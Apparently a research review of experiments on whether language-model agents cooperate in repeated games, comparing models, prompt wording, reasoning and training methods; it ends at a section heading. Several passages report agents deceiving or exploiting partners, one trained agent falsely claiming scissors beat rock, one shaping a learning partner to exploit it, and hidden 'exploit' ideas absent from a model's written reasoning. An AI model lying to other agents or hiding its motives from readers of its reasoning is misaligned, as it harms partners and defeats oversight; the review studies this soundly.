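Affonso gave 25 models from seven developers the same 38 games. Ten of them measure cooperation: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games, a shared stock, a shared restaurant bill, and a choice of whether to visit a bar that may be crowded. The prompt announced the number of rounds, usually ten, showed the full history and used neutral letters for the moves. It stated no goal. These are the percentages of cooperative choices across the ten games:

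| Developer | Cooperation rates |
|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Claude Opus 4.6: 71.5; Sonnet 4.6: 70.9; Opus 4.5: 70.4; Sonnet 4.5: 69.0; Haiku 4.5: 39.8 (39.3 with reasoning) |
| **OpenAI** | GPT-4.1: 53.7; GPT-4o Mini: 50.3; GPT-5.4: 48.4; GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5; GPT-5.3: 23.0; GPT-4.1 Nano: 15.1; GPT-5 Mini: 6.3; GPT-5 Nano: 1.5 |
| **Google** | Gemini 3 Flash: 56.8; 3 Pro: 56.2; 3.1 Pro: 35.7; 2.5 Flash: 28.5 (26.5 with reasoning); 2.0 Flash: 8.3 |
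| **Others** | Qwen 3.5 Flash: 49.4; Ministral 14B: 37.5; DeepSeek R1: 36.6; DeepSeek V3: 31.0; Llama 3.3 70B: 19.9 |

The models differed much less in coordination games, where their success rates all fell between 62% and 85%. Differences in general ability are therefore unlikely to explain the whole spread in cooperation.

Affonso calls a model's developer the dominant predictor of cooperation. That fits Anthropic's four larger models, which are within 2.5 points of one another, but OpenAI's and Google's models each span about 50 points. Anthropic's models are also more alike in their written explanations than OpenAI's are. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores mean a developer's models write more like one another than like other models, Anthropic's average 0.48 and OpenAI's −0.60.

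Some of the spread between models also comes from their opponents. Nine larger models played only scripted strategies, while the other sixteen also played one another, including habitual defectors such as GPT-5 Nano. Opus 4.6 was responding to a cooperative move 72% of the time, and Haiku 4.5 only 50%. If Haiku had responded to each kind of move as it did but met cooperation as often as Opus, its cooperation rate after the first round would have been about 51% instead of 37%, cutting the gap between the two models from 32 points to 17. The adjustment is rough, because opponents also react to what a model does, but it weakens Affonso's suggestion that Anthropic's more capable models are 30 points more cooperative.

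### How models respond to a partner's last move

Separating the rates by the partner's previous move removes much of this problem. Affonso highlights four profiles, though many models fall somewhere between them:

| Profile | Example | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict reciprocator** | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| **Grudge-holder** | Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
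| **Unconditional defector** | GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| **Anti-reciprocator** | Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

The unconditional defectors are the clearest group. GPT-5 Nano cooperated after only about 22 of the 1,043 rounds in which its partner had cooperated, so retaliation doesn't explain its low cooperation rate.

The distinction between strict reciprocators and grudge-holders is much less well supported. Opus 4.6 cooperated after about 8 of 179 defections, and Gemini 3 Pro, which Affonso calls a grudge-holder, did so after about 5 of 181. GPT-4.1 cooperated after defections even less often than Gemini 3 Pro, but Affonso lists it among the strict reciprocators. This measure also can't separate the two types, because tit-for-tat and grim trigger score the same on it.

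### Stability across games and across versions

Some models behave similarly in different kinds of game, but any disposition this reflects is narrower than general kindness. GPT-5 Nano had the lowest trust score, 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the lowest cooperation rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest trust score, 0.66, and one of the highest cooperation rates. But Llama 3.3 scored 0.59 for trust and cooperated only 20% of the time, though it contributed nearly everything in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods game. Models that cooperated more didn't demand less when bargaining over how to divide a sum.

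A model can have a consistent tendency that its successor does not share. Among OpenAI's Mini models, cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 39% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% in GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8% to 29% to 57% over three generations. Different opponents can't explain these shifts, because all six models played in the larger tournament. Neither trend held across all of the developer's models. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 20 points less than Gemini 3 Pro.

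Affonso warns that a company moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get an agent that defects 33 times as often. Based on the reported rates, defection would rise from about 50% to 94%, less than double. The 33 is the ratio of GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate to GPT-5 Nano's.

The larger models played each combination of game and opponent only once, so small differences between them mean little. Affonso also planned to vary the cover story, the stated goal and the agents' personalities, but did not do so at scale. The results therefore can't show whether a model's tendency would stay the same under a different prompt.

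### Why Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperates in one study and defects in another

Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 69% of its choices in Affonso's games and almost never in CoopEval's single-round games. At least three things changed between them:

| | Affonso | CoopEval, one round | CoopEval, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stated goal** | None | Maximize own points | Maximize own points |
| **Length** | Usually ten rounds, announced | One round | 80% chance of another round |
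| **Partners** | Scripted strategies | Language models | Language models |
| **Result for Sonnet 4.5** | Cooperated 69% of the time | Payoff score of 0.11 | Payoff score of 0.62 |

The length of the game matters most. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, repeating the game raised Claude's score from 0.11 to 0.62 of the gains available from cooperation, with the same goal and the same set of models. The score also depends on what Claude's partners did, so it isn't a cooperation rate, but Claude could hardly have earned so much if everyone had kept defecting. An instruction to maximize points therefore doesn't make Claude defect in every game.

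Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 32% of the time in the final round of Affonso's games, which offers the same incentives as a single-round game. This is roughly how much cooperation is left for the other differences to explain. The missing goal could account for it, but so could nine rounds of history with a partner who had often cooperated. The two studies can't separate these causes.

The choice of partners can't directly explain defection in a single round, since neither player sees the other's move before choosing. It matters in repeated games, where an agent that reciprocates cooperates more often with cooperative partners. The payoffs are also an unlikely cause, because Claude defected more in CoopEval, where defection was less tempting. Defecting against a cooperator earns 1 point more than cooperating in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, compared with 2 points more in Affonso's standard version.

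A direct test would give Sonnet 4.5 the same payoffs in one-round and ten-round games, each with and without the instruction to maximize its points.

### What a stated goal changes

A related experiment did isolate the goal, with other models and another game. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six agents started with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, an agent could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool reached 120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, everyone lost their remaining units with a probability p, stated in the prompt. An equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round.

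Suppose the other five agents each give 20. An agent that also gives 20 keeps the other 20 for certain. One that gives nothing keeps all 40 with probability 1 − p, for an average of 40(1 − p). Giving is at least as good when

20 ≥ 40(1 − p), or p ≥ ½.

Above this point, the group as a whole also does better by meeting the target, and below it, by giving nothing. At zero risk, contributing achieves nothing because everyone keeps their remaining units.

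The original prompt called the pool a "climate account" and wrote that the group "must" reach its target, but set no goal for the individual agent. The researchers replaced this language with neutral terms, then added a statement that only the agent's own final cash payoff mattered to it. All six agents in each group were copies of the same model. The table gives the average number of units each agent contributed:

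| | No risk, original wording | No risk, neutral wording | No risk, selfish goal added | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

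Removing the moral language made little difference, but stating a selfish goal nearly eliminated the pointless contributions from Claude and Gemini and sharply reduced Qwen's. Some of the models' apparent disposition to cooperate may therefore be what they do when they aren't given a goal. This is good evidence that the instruction matters in studies of cooperation, though it doesn't measure how much of Sonnet 4.5's defection in CoopEval came from the instruction.

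Huynh and colleagues tried only one phrasing of the goal and didn't test a version that told the agent to care about the group's payoff. The selfish instruction may have worked partly by making the agents consider what their contributions would achieve, and any clearly stated goal might do the same.

### Responding to partners but not to risk

Without a stated goal, the size of the risk hardly affected most models. Claude, Gemini, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen each contributed almost the same amount at every risk from 10% to 100%. In an earlier experiment with people under the same rules, half of the groups reached the target when the risk was 90% and none did when it was 10%.

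Contributing the same amount at every risk level above zero isn't necessarily a mistake. Losing everything may be bad enough that a very cautious agent would rather give 20 units than take a 10% chance of it. But caution can't explain contributing when there is no risk.

Most of the models also seemed able to compare the options. In separate calls, the researchers asked whether contributing 2 units every round and meeting the target had a higher average payoff than contributing nothing and missing it. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but the copies playing the game kept contributing the same amount. An agent may be able to work out its incentives when asked and still not use them when it acts.

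The models did respond to their partners. Huynh and colleagues placed one agent with five scripted players who all gave 0, 2 or 4 units in every round. For the same four models, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions. Risk, including its interaction with the type of partner, explained at most 5%, whereas it would explain about half for an agent that always chose the best reply.

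When their partners gave nothing, Qwen and Grok each contributed more than 11 units after the target had become impossible to reach, while the other three models almost stopped contributing. The prompt didn't display the pool's running total, so some of these wasted contributions may come from arithmetic errors.

Qwen also often gave nothing in the last round. When a group needed only one more round of equal contributions to reach its target, Qwen withheld its share 92% of the time and Gemini 0.1% of the time. As a result, groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, while groups of six Gemini agents never failed.

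Keeping the last 2 units can be a very bad choice for Qwen itself. If it has already given 18 units and the others will each give 2 more, one final contribution leaves it with 20 units for certain. Skipping that contribution leaves it with 22 units at risk, worth 2.2 on average if the chance of losing them is 90%. Defecting in the last round is standard advice for a prisoner's dilemma, so Qwen may be applying it to a game where it doesn't fit. Incentives don't easily explain its behaviour, since it skipped the last round as often when its contribution was essential as when it wasn't.

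### Larger stakes and other languages

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the best choice unchanged for an agent that cares only about its average payoff. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) tested whether it changes the behavior of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, all now old models. The agents played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas and tried to keep their penalties low. Each agent received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, it received 0 and the cooperator received 10. The researchers then multiplied all four penalties by 0.1 or 10.

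Each model cooperated more at the two higher stakes levels than at the lowest. When a program classified the agents' strategies, the share of GPT-4o agents that always defected fell from about 49% at the lowest stakes to 21% at the highest, while Mistral's share barely changed. Only the size of the numbers differed between levels, so a rational agent would have played the same way at each. Mistral came closer to this than GPT-4o, although the paper describes GPT-4o as a rational agent that responds well to penalties and Mistral as stubborn. The models may respond less to a penalty of 0.2 because the number is so small.

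The effect was also small, with stakes explaining about 2.5% of the variation in strategies. Each prompt assigned the agent a cooperative or a selfish personality, so the results don't show how these models would play without one.

In an evolutionary simulation with the same penalties, higher stakes led to almost universal defection. The paper attributes the language models' different behavior partly to their training to be helpful and harmless. But players in the simulation copy others who earn more, and multiplying the payoffs makes them do so more reliably, so defection spreads more readily whenever it earns more. The simulation therefore doesn't show that a single agent should defect more when the stakes rise.

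The same experiment used prompts in five languages, with the same penalties in each. The program classified 30% of strategies as constant defection in Arabic, 28% in Chinese, 25% in Vietnamese, 24% in French and 22% in English. Native speakers checked the translations, so the differences probably don't come from obvious translation errors. The differences are modest, but they would not appear if behavior depended only on incentives or on a fixed disposition.

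### When one sentence changes the choice

Lorè and Heydari's *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023), an early comparison of the effects of a game's rules and its setting, found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 adjusted their play to both. People are also sensitive to wording. In an experiment the paper cites, they chose differently depending on whether a game was called a Wall Street venture or a community project.

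A much smaller change can have a large effect on some models. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, asked seven models how many tokens to take from a pool shared by four players, from 0 to 30. The group earns the most if each player takes about 11.5. If each takes about 18.4, nobody can gain by changing their own amount. The prompt already contained a suggested number, followed by one of four sentences about it. The table gives the probability, in per cent, that a model chose 26 when that was the suggestion, though neither calculation recommends it:

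| | Pre-selected, but you can change it | Pre-filled; keep it or choose another | Shown by default; select whatever you prefer | The system suggests it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.1** | 98 | 92 | 97 | 100 |
| **GPT-5.4** | 27 | 88 | 50 | 38 |
| **GPT-5.4 nano** | 33 | 86 | 71 | 100 |
| **Gemma 4 31B** | 62 | 99 | 49 | 100 |
| **Qwen3.5-9B** | 27 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

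Qwen's result is striking because all four sentences leave it free to choose and none changes the payoffs. Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that wording matters more than the model. Their results support the claim that wording has a large effect, but the model clearly matters too, since GPT-5.1 nearly always followed the suggestion and Llama almost never did.

Even Llama's resistance to suggestions was specific to this game. In a second game, if the players gave at least 60 tokens between them, they received a common benefit and got their contributions back. Otherwise, they lost their contributions. When the suggestion differed from its usual choice, Llama followed it almost every time under the first of the four wordings. GPT-5.4 almost entirely ignored suggestions in the second game. Neither model has a general tendency to follow or resist suggestions.

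The experiment may exaggerate how strongly wording affects deployed agents. The models had to answer with a number without reasoning first, which gave them little chance to work out the payoffs. A suggested value can also indicate what a user wants, so following it is not always a failure of judgement, although here the prompt gave no reason to think that 26 was a good choice.

### Asking models for whole strategies

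Models can also write a complete strategy in advance, which a program then plays. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis et al., 2025) introduced this approach, and *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated it with four newer models. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and turned them into computer code. The strategies played one another in matches of 1,000 rounds. In a simulated population of 12 agents, types that earned more then tended to replace those that earned less, until only one type was left.

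When the three types started in equal numbers, aggressive strategies took over in at most 27% of runs, less than the 33% expected by chance. This mainly shows which strategies earned more, since the prompts had asked for all three types, though Zúñiga Bolívar interprets it as a cooperative bias in the models. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies averaged 1.08 points a round against its cooperative strategies, which averaged 3 against each other. The cooperative strategies did well by refusing to cooperate with aggressors, as theory predicts for such long games.

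The neutral strategies are better evidence of a model's own tendency, because the prompt asked for neither aggression nor cooperation. When these strategies played one another, GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperated 88% of the time and the other three models' almost always cooperated.

The way Zúñiga Bolívar asked for the strategies also had a large effect. One prompt described the game directly, another disguised it as a situation such as a trade negotiation, and a third had the model criticise and rewrite its first attempt. The table gives the percentage of runs in which aggressive strategies took over when 8 of the 12 agents started with them. By chance alone, they would take over in 67% of runs. The last two rows come from Willis and colleagues' study.

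| | Direct description | Disguised game | Rewritten strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 12 | 32 | 59 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 24 | 65 | 56 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 36 | 60 | 62 |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 22 | 46 | 28 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 36 | 41 | 50 |
| **GPT-4o** | 66 | 35 | 49 |

Zúñiga Bolívar calls the developer the strongest correlate of the outcome. But rewriting moved Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 12% to 59%, a larger difference than any between the four newer models under the direct description. Differences between developers could also reflect programming rather than cooperation, as Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges, because each model turned its own strategies into code.

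The evidence for stability across versions is also mixed. With equal starting numbers and the direct description, aggressive strategies won 4% of runs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2% for Sonnet 4.6. Zúñiga Bolívar takes this as a sign that Anthropic's models have kept the same basic disposition. But when aggressive agents began as the majority, aggressive strategies won 36% of runs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 12% for Sonnet 4.6.

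The size of the population can also affect which behaviour spreads, even if each model plays the same way. In the collective-risk game, Huynh and colleagues simulated agents that switched to models with higher payoffs. Within a group, the agent that contributes least keeps the most, so a population of only six agents favoured Qwen. With 30 agents meeting in random groups, Gemini did best when the risk was 50% or 90%, because its groups met their targets more often.

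Rankings of developers also change from study to study. In Vallinder and Hughes' donation game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. Payne and Alloui-Cros found OpenAI's models more cooperative than Google's. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative model in Zúñiga Bolívar's simulations, but its earlier GPT-5 Mini was among the least cooperative in Affonso's games. These studies differ in their games, prompts and model versions, so a developer's name doesn't reliably predict how its next agent will behave.

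## Evidence from reasoning and retraining

Two models from the same developer may differ in their training and in whether they write out long reasoning before answering. Researchers have varied each of these while keeping the game the same, which helps show how much of an agent's behaviour comes from the agent rather than the game.

### Reasoning before a single decision

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) first tested GPT-4o in a single-round public goods game. Each of four players had 100 points and could keep them or put them into a pot, which was doubled and split equally, so a player who contributed got back 50 of their own 100 points. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. When it had to write five or six steps of reasoning first, its contribution rate fell by about 60%, and with fifteen steps the rate was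 33%. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again lowered the rate by 58%, although a rate that starts at 96% has little room to rise.

They then compared four models with reasoning counterparts from the same developers. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player could give 100 points to a partner, who received double. In the dictator game, the model had 100 points, its partner had none, and the model decided how many to hand over. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model cooperated, and the average percentage it gave away as dictator, first without extended reasoning and then with it:

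| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o, o1** | 95, 16 | 96, 20 | 50, 42 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking** | 96, 3 | 100, 2 | 47, 30 |
| **DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1** | 3, 0 | 23, 0 | 49, 28 |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking** | 100, 96 | 99, 93 | 41, 32 |

Every pair cooperated less with reasoning, but the size of the drop varied enormously. DeepSeek-V3 defected without extended reasoning, while Claude kept cooperating when extended reasoning was on. Claude's is the only pair in the table that compares the same model with reasoning on and off. The other reasoning models were trained differently from their counterparts, so their larger drops could come from that training as well as from the reasoning itself.

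Reasoning had a less consistent effect on punishment. When a player had taken points from someone else, the model could give up 6 of its own points to remove 30 from the offender. GPT-4o did so in 98 trials and the reasoning model o1 in 59, but DeepSeek's rate rose from 95 to 100 with reasoning.

Li and Shirado also mixed GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds, without telling them that the game would repeat. Within a mixed group, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions. But groups with more o1 agents earned less, from 3,932 points with none to 740 with four. Both models' behaviour also depended on their partners. GPT-4o gave less over time when grouped with o1, and o1 gave more when grouped with GPT-4o.

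### Does reasoning supply the goal?

These prompts did not tell the models to maximize their points, so o1 was not following an instruction when it defected. The models may have set that goal themselves. In one trial, GPT-4o wrote five steps, the last of which was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest.

In the dictator game, however, where any gift is a pure loss, o1 gave away 42 points on average and kept everything in only 16% of trials, which suggests that reasoning doesn't simply make models selfish. One possible explanation is fairness. The dictator's partner starts with nothing, while both players in the prisoner's dilemma start with 100 points, so an agent that avoids unequal outcomes and predicts that its partner will defect would give in the first game and not in the second. Another is that reasoning leads a model to the textbook solution of a famous game, which for the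 prisoner's dilemma is to defect.

Later models also defect without extended reasoning. In CoopEval's single-round games, Tewolde and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning and a small Qwen3 model defected as consistently as the reasoning models. They speculate that developers now train all their models on reasoning that earlier models generated. A model could then reach the same conclusion without writing out the steps. The evidence for this is limited, because the Qwen model did write out its reasoning in these games and only Gemini gave a decision alone. The prompt also told every model to maximize its own points.

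Reasoning can lead a model with a selfish goal to cooperate, since the same reasoning models cooperated once contracts made it profitable. The evidence that reasoning also makes models adopt their own score as the goal comes mainly from older models. An experimenter could test this idea by switching one model's reasoning on and off while telling it to maximize its own points, telling it to maximize the group's points, or giving it no goal. If reasoning only helps a model pursue the goal in its prompt, it should increase contributions when the model is told to maximize the group's points.

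### Following a choice through the reasoning

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube looked for the point at which reasoning changes a decision. When they interrupted their model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, after each sentence, they asked for its next move as well as its partner's strategy, so they could follow both judgements as the reasoning grew. The table gives percentages before any reasoning and after all of it, for four of the five partners in their 250 games:

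| Partner | Probability of defecting | Partner identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 27, then 83 | 2, then 88 |
| **Always defects** | 34, then 94 | 91, then 96 |
| **Moves at random** | 32, then 87 | 0, then 26 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 29, then 65 | 49, then 51 |

The model leaned towards cooperation before it reasoned and towards defection afterwards, much as GPT-4o did. Among these four partners, defection was a mistake only against tit-for-tat. The model usually defected against the random partner, which was the right choice, but it seldom recognised that the partner was random, so a good choice is poor evidence of good reasoning.

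The model's judgement about its partner generally settled before its choice of move. The judgement stopped changing about 29% of the way through the reasoning against a partner that always defected, and about 88% against tit-for-tat. The choice of move typically settled only at 98%. Changes in the judgement also predicted later changes in the choice better than the reverse. This model's reasoning therefore doesn't look like a justification for a decision already made, though some earlier research found that pattern in other models.

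This evidence is limited because one judgement can precede another without causing it, and the model might not have acted on an answer that the experimenters forced halfway through its reasoning. They also deleted single sentences from finished reasoning and measured how much the model's predictions of the later text changed. This identified sentences that influenced the later text, such as a statement that the partner had cooperated in almost every round, but those sentences may not have affected the final move.

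### What the written reasoning leaves out

The model's internal activity, the numbers it computes between reading a word and producing the next, contained ideas that it never wrote down. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a method called the Jacobian lens to estimate which words the activity at each point was making more likely, and kept the top twenty. In 74% of rounds, "exploit" or a related word appeared in these lists but nowhere in the written reasoning. The figure was 71% for words about punishment and retaliation, and 97% for a group that included "vulnerable", "selfish" and "sucker". It was only 2% for words about reciprocity, because the model usually wrote them down as well.

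The hidden words varied somewhat with the partner. Those related to "exploit" were rarest against a partner that always defected and more common against partners that moved at random or always cooperated. From the words alone, this could reflect either an opportunity to exploit the partner or a fear of being exploited. A word also has many chances to appear among twenty candidates when the reasoning is long. The main limitation is that the researchers did not test whether removing these ideas from the model's activity would change its choices, which they suggest for future work.

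Written reasoning is therefore useful for finding errors, such as a miscalculated payoff or a tit-for-tat player mistaken for a permanent defector. But an agent may have motives it doesn't mention, and the reasons it gives may not have affected its choice. Experimenters can test a stated reason by changing the facts it depends on. If an agent writes that it defected because its partner never cooperates, they can show it a cooperative record and see whether it changes its move. If it still defects, the stated reason wasn't necessary for its defection.

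### Training a model to look ahead

Researchers can also train a model to reason differently and see whether its choices change. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues noticed that models that kept cooperating despite long records used more forward-looking words. With 80 rounds visible, these words made up 50% of the forward-looking and backward-looking terms counted in cases where cooperation was stable, and 34% in the others. But this might only mean that cooperative models write in a cooperative way.

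They therefore collected reasoning from the public goods game, kept the examples that dwelt on long-term consequences, and trained Mistral-7B on them. The method, LoRA, leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional parameters. The table gives cooperation rates with 80 visible rounds:

| | Public goods | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game | Traveler's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
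| **Before training** | 50.3 | 85.3 | 34.8 | 16.6 |
| **After training** | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.9 |

The gains range from 14.7 to 79.3 percentage points, and the two largest are in games that the training did not include. The model can't have achieved this just by learning to repeat a label, because the cooperative move was A0 in the training examples but A3 in the traveler's dilemma, and the prisoner's dilemma used labels that never appeared in training. This suggests that training can give a model a tendency to cooperate despite a long record.

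It is less clear what that tendency is. Liu and colleagues selected the examples for their style of reasoning, not for the move, but 98% of them ended in cooperation. The model may have learned to look ahead, or it may have learned to end its reasoning about these games with the cooperative option, whatever its label. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their selection makes the second possibility less likely but doesn't rule it out. Training a second copy of the model on equally cooperative examples without forward-looking reasoning would help separate the two.

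The trained model also played only copies of itself. If both players always cooperate, neither has to respond to a defector, so an agent that values the future would look the same as one that cooperates unconditionally. The trained model's contributions in the public goods game rose to almost 100% even with two visible rounds, where long memory was not the problem. Testing the model with a partner that always defects, or in a game likely to end after one round, would show whether it had learned when cooperation is a bad idea.

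### What ordinary training does

Developers already retrain their models before release. A model first learns to predict text, then usually learns from examples of good answers, and finally from ratings or rewards. Li and Shirado suggest that this later training explains GPT-4o's generosity, because people reward helpful and cooperative answers.

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, compared the three stages directly in seven families of small open models, and found a tendency in the opposite direction. Copies of each model played 200 rounds with one another, with a stated 99% chance of another round and an instruction to pursue long-run payoff. These are average cooperation rates when agents could see up to 40 past rounds:

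| | Text prediction only | After example answers | After ratings or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods, 0.8 back per unit contributed** | 59.8 | 43.2 | 42.2 |
| **Public goods, 0.4 back per unit** | 57.2 | 33.7 | 31.4 |
| **Donation game, benefits 2.4 times the cost** | 54.3 | 15.9 | 11.7 |
| **Donation game, benefits 1.1 times the cost** | 54.3 | 13.4 | 8.7 |

Later training also made the models more sensitive to long histories. On average across six games, lengthening the visible history from two rounds to forty lowered cooperation by about 1 point in the original models, 8 points after training on example answers, and 11 points after the final stage of training.

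The original models are a doubtful baseline for cooperation. A model that can't follow the rules and picks one of two moves at random will cooperate half the time, regardless of the payoffs or its partner's moves. The rate of 54.3% at both ends of the donation game is close to that. Random choice can't be the whole explanation, since the same models cooperated about 87% of the time in a game where players benefit from joining a project if enough others join. But some of what *Coopshift* measures may be models learning to play the game at all.

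The trained models responded more to payoffs, which is some evidence that they track incentives, but they seem to have attended mainly to the current round. In the donation game, constant cooperation can be an equilibrium when δ exceeds the cost divided by the total benefit to others. That threshold is 0.42 for the larger benefit and 0.91 for the smaller. The stated 99% is above both, but the trained models rarely gave. They may have ignored the future, or they may have expected their partners to defect, in which case defecting was correct.

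### Rewarding an agent for its own points

In reinforcement learning, a model plays a game many times, and training makes the moves that earned more points more likely. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models this way against copies of themselves, rewarding each agent with its own points. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every model cooperated some of the time at first and almost never by the end. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) found the same when they trained two copies of a small Gemma model separately.

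Both agents drift towards defection even though mutual cooperation would earn them more. Standard training treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment. If the partner's next move doesn't depend on the agent's last one, defecting earns more in every round, so training reinforces it. This happens before either agent has learned to retaliate reliably enough to make defection unprofitable.

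Piche and colleagues countered this with a method called Advantage Alignment, which changes how strongly the training reinforces each move. Let A_t be how much better than expected the agent's move in round t turned out for the agent, and B_t the same for its partner. Ordinary training reinforces the move in proportion to A_t. Advantage Alignment uses

A_t + βγB_t(γA_{t−1} + γ²A_{t−2} + …),

where γ discounts more distant rounds and β sets the strength of the new term. If recent rounds have gone well for the agent, the term in brackets is positive, and training reinforces moves that help the partner. If they have gone badly, it reinforces moves that hurt the partner. The agent therefore learns something close to tit-for-tat. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents averaged 2.96 points a round with the new term and 1.0 without it.

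### New partners

A second game shows how well the learned strategy copes with unfamiliar partners. Two agents divide ten coins in each round. Each holds a private rock, paper or scissors hand, and the agent with the winning hand values a coin at 10 while the other values it at 1. They exchange messages and then propose how many coins to take. The pair earns the most if both are honest about their hands and the coins go to whoever values them more. The table gives the points per round that the agent named in each row earned against each partner:

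| | Selfish partner | Generous partner | Reciprocal partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish: rewarded for its own points** | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| **Generous: rewarded for both players' points** | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| **Reciprocal: Advantage Alignment** | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

Generous agents do best with each other but are easy to exploit. The best reply to a reciprocal or selfish partner is to behave the same way, as in the theory of repeated games. Even the reciprocal agents took more than an equal share from generous partners.

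Piche and colleagues also trained a new selfish agent against partners that could no longer learn. The new agent learned to cooperate with the reciprocal agent, because no other strategy scored higher. Against GPT-OSS-120B with low reasoning effort, it learned to exploit, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock, which the larger model accepted. Cooperation that survives among familiar partners can therefore fail against an agent trained to exploit it.

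A partner that keeps learning can also be exploited through its own training. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained one agent to maximize its points over several games, while its partner updated its parameters between games. The first agent learned to play so that these updates made the partner exploitable. In games where both players gain from coordinating, the same method raised their joint payoff. The researchers tested each agent only with the partner it had trained alongside, so they did not show that it could influence a new partner in the same way.

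Advantage Alignment isn't yet reliable. Two of eight training runs ended in selfish play, and when Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to another model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down into malformed answers. The method also needs access to the partner's rewards during training, which companies with competing agents might not share. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) reports a simpler method, in which agents learned to cooperate just by training against a wide variety of partners. This training made them good at adapting to each partner, which let two agents put pressure on each other until both cooperated. The paper suggests that this method could also work for language models, because they already adapt to what they read and are trained on varied material.

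### New games

Piche and colleagues tested agents with new partners but didn't test whether an agent trained in one game would cooperate in another. To test this, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a small Gemma model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They rewarded it either for its own points or for following a moral principle, such as maximizing the players' combined payoff. Training with moral rewards could undo selfish play the model had learned earlier, and some of the moral strategies carried over to four other two-player games.

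The transfer had limits. Some agents had learned to cooperate whatever their partner did, which makes them easy to exploit. The learned behaviour also did not persist when the researchers swapped the labels of the moves. An agent that had learned a principle should choose the same action under either label, so the model had probably learned, in part, a preference for a particular word. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the new games were too similar to the training game to prove that the model had generalised.

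This objection is weaker for the Mistral experiment, whose games had different labels, numbers of players and roles. But all four games were social dilemmas, so the experiment can't show what the trained model would do when cooperating helps nobody. Tennant and colleagues included a game in which both players earn the most if both defect. An agent trained to maximize the combined payoff should switch to defecting in that game, while one trained only to favour a label, or a move that once earned rewards, would keep cooperating.

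## Agents in simulated markets, shared resources and work tasks

In most laboratory games, the prompt lists the possible moves and their payoffs. Researchers have begun to study agents in simulated jobs, such as booking appointments or running a shop, where the prompt has no such list. The agent has to notice that other agents want the same thing and work out how its choices will affect them.

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, a simulation that tests whether agents can use a shared resource sustainably. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) point out in *Worse Together* that GovSim and CoopEval both score agents by their payoffs in a game. Their experiment instead measures results that a user would notice, such as whether an urgent patient got an appointment.

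### One agent for each user

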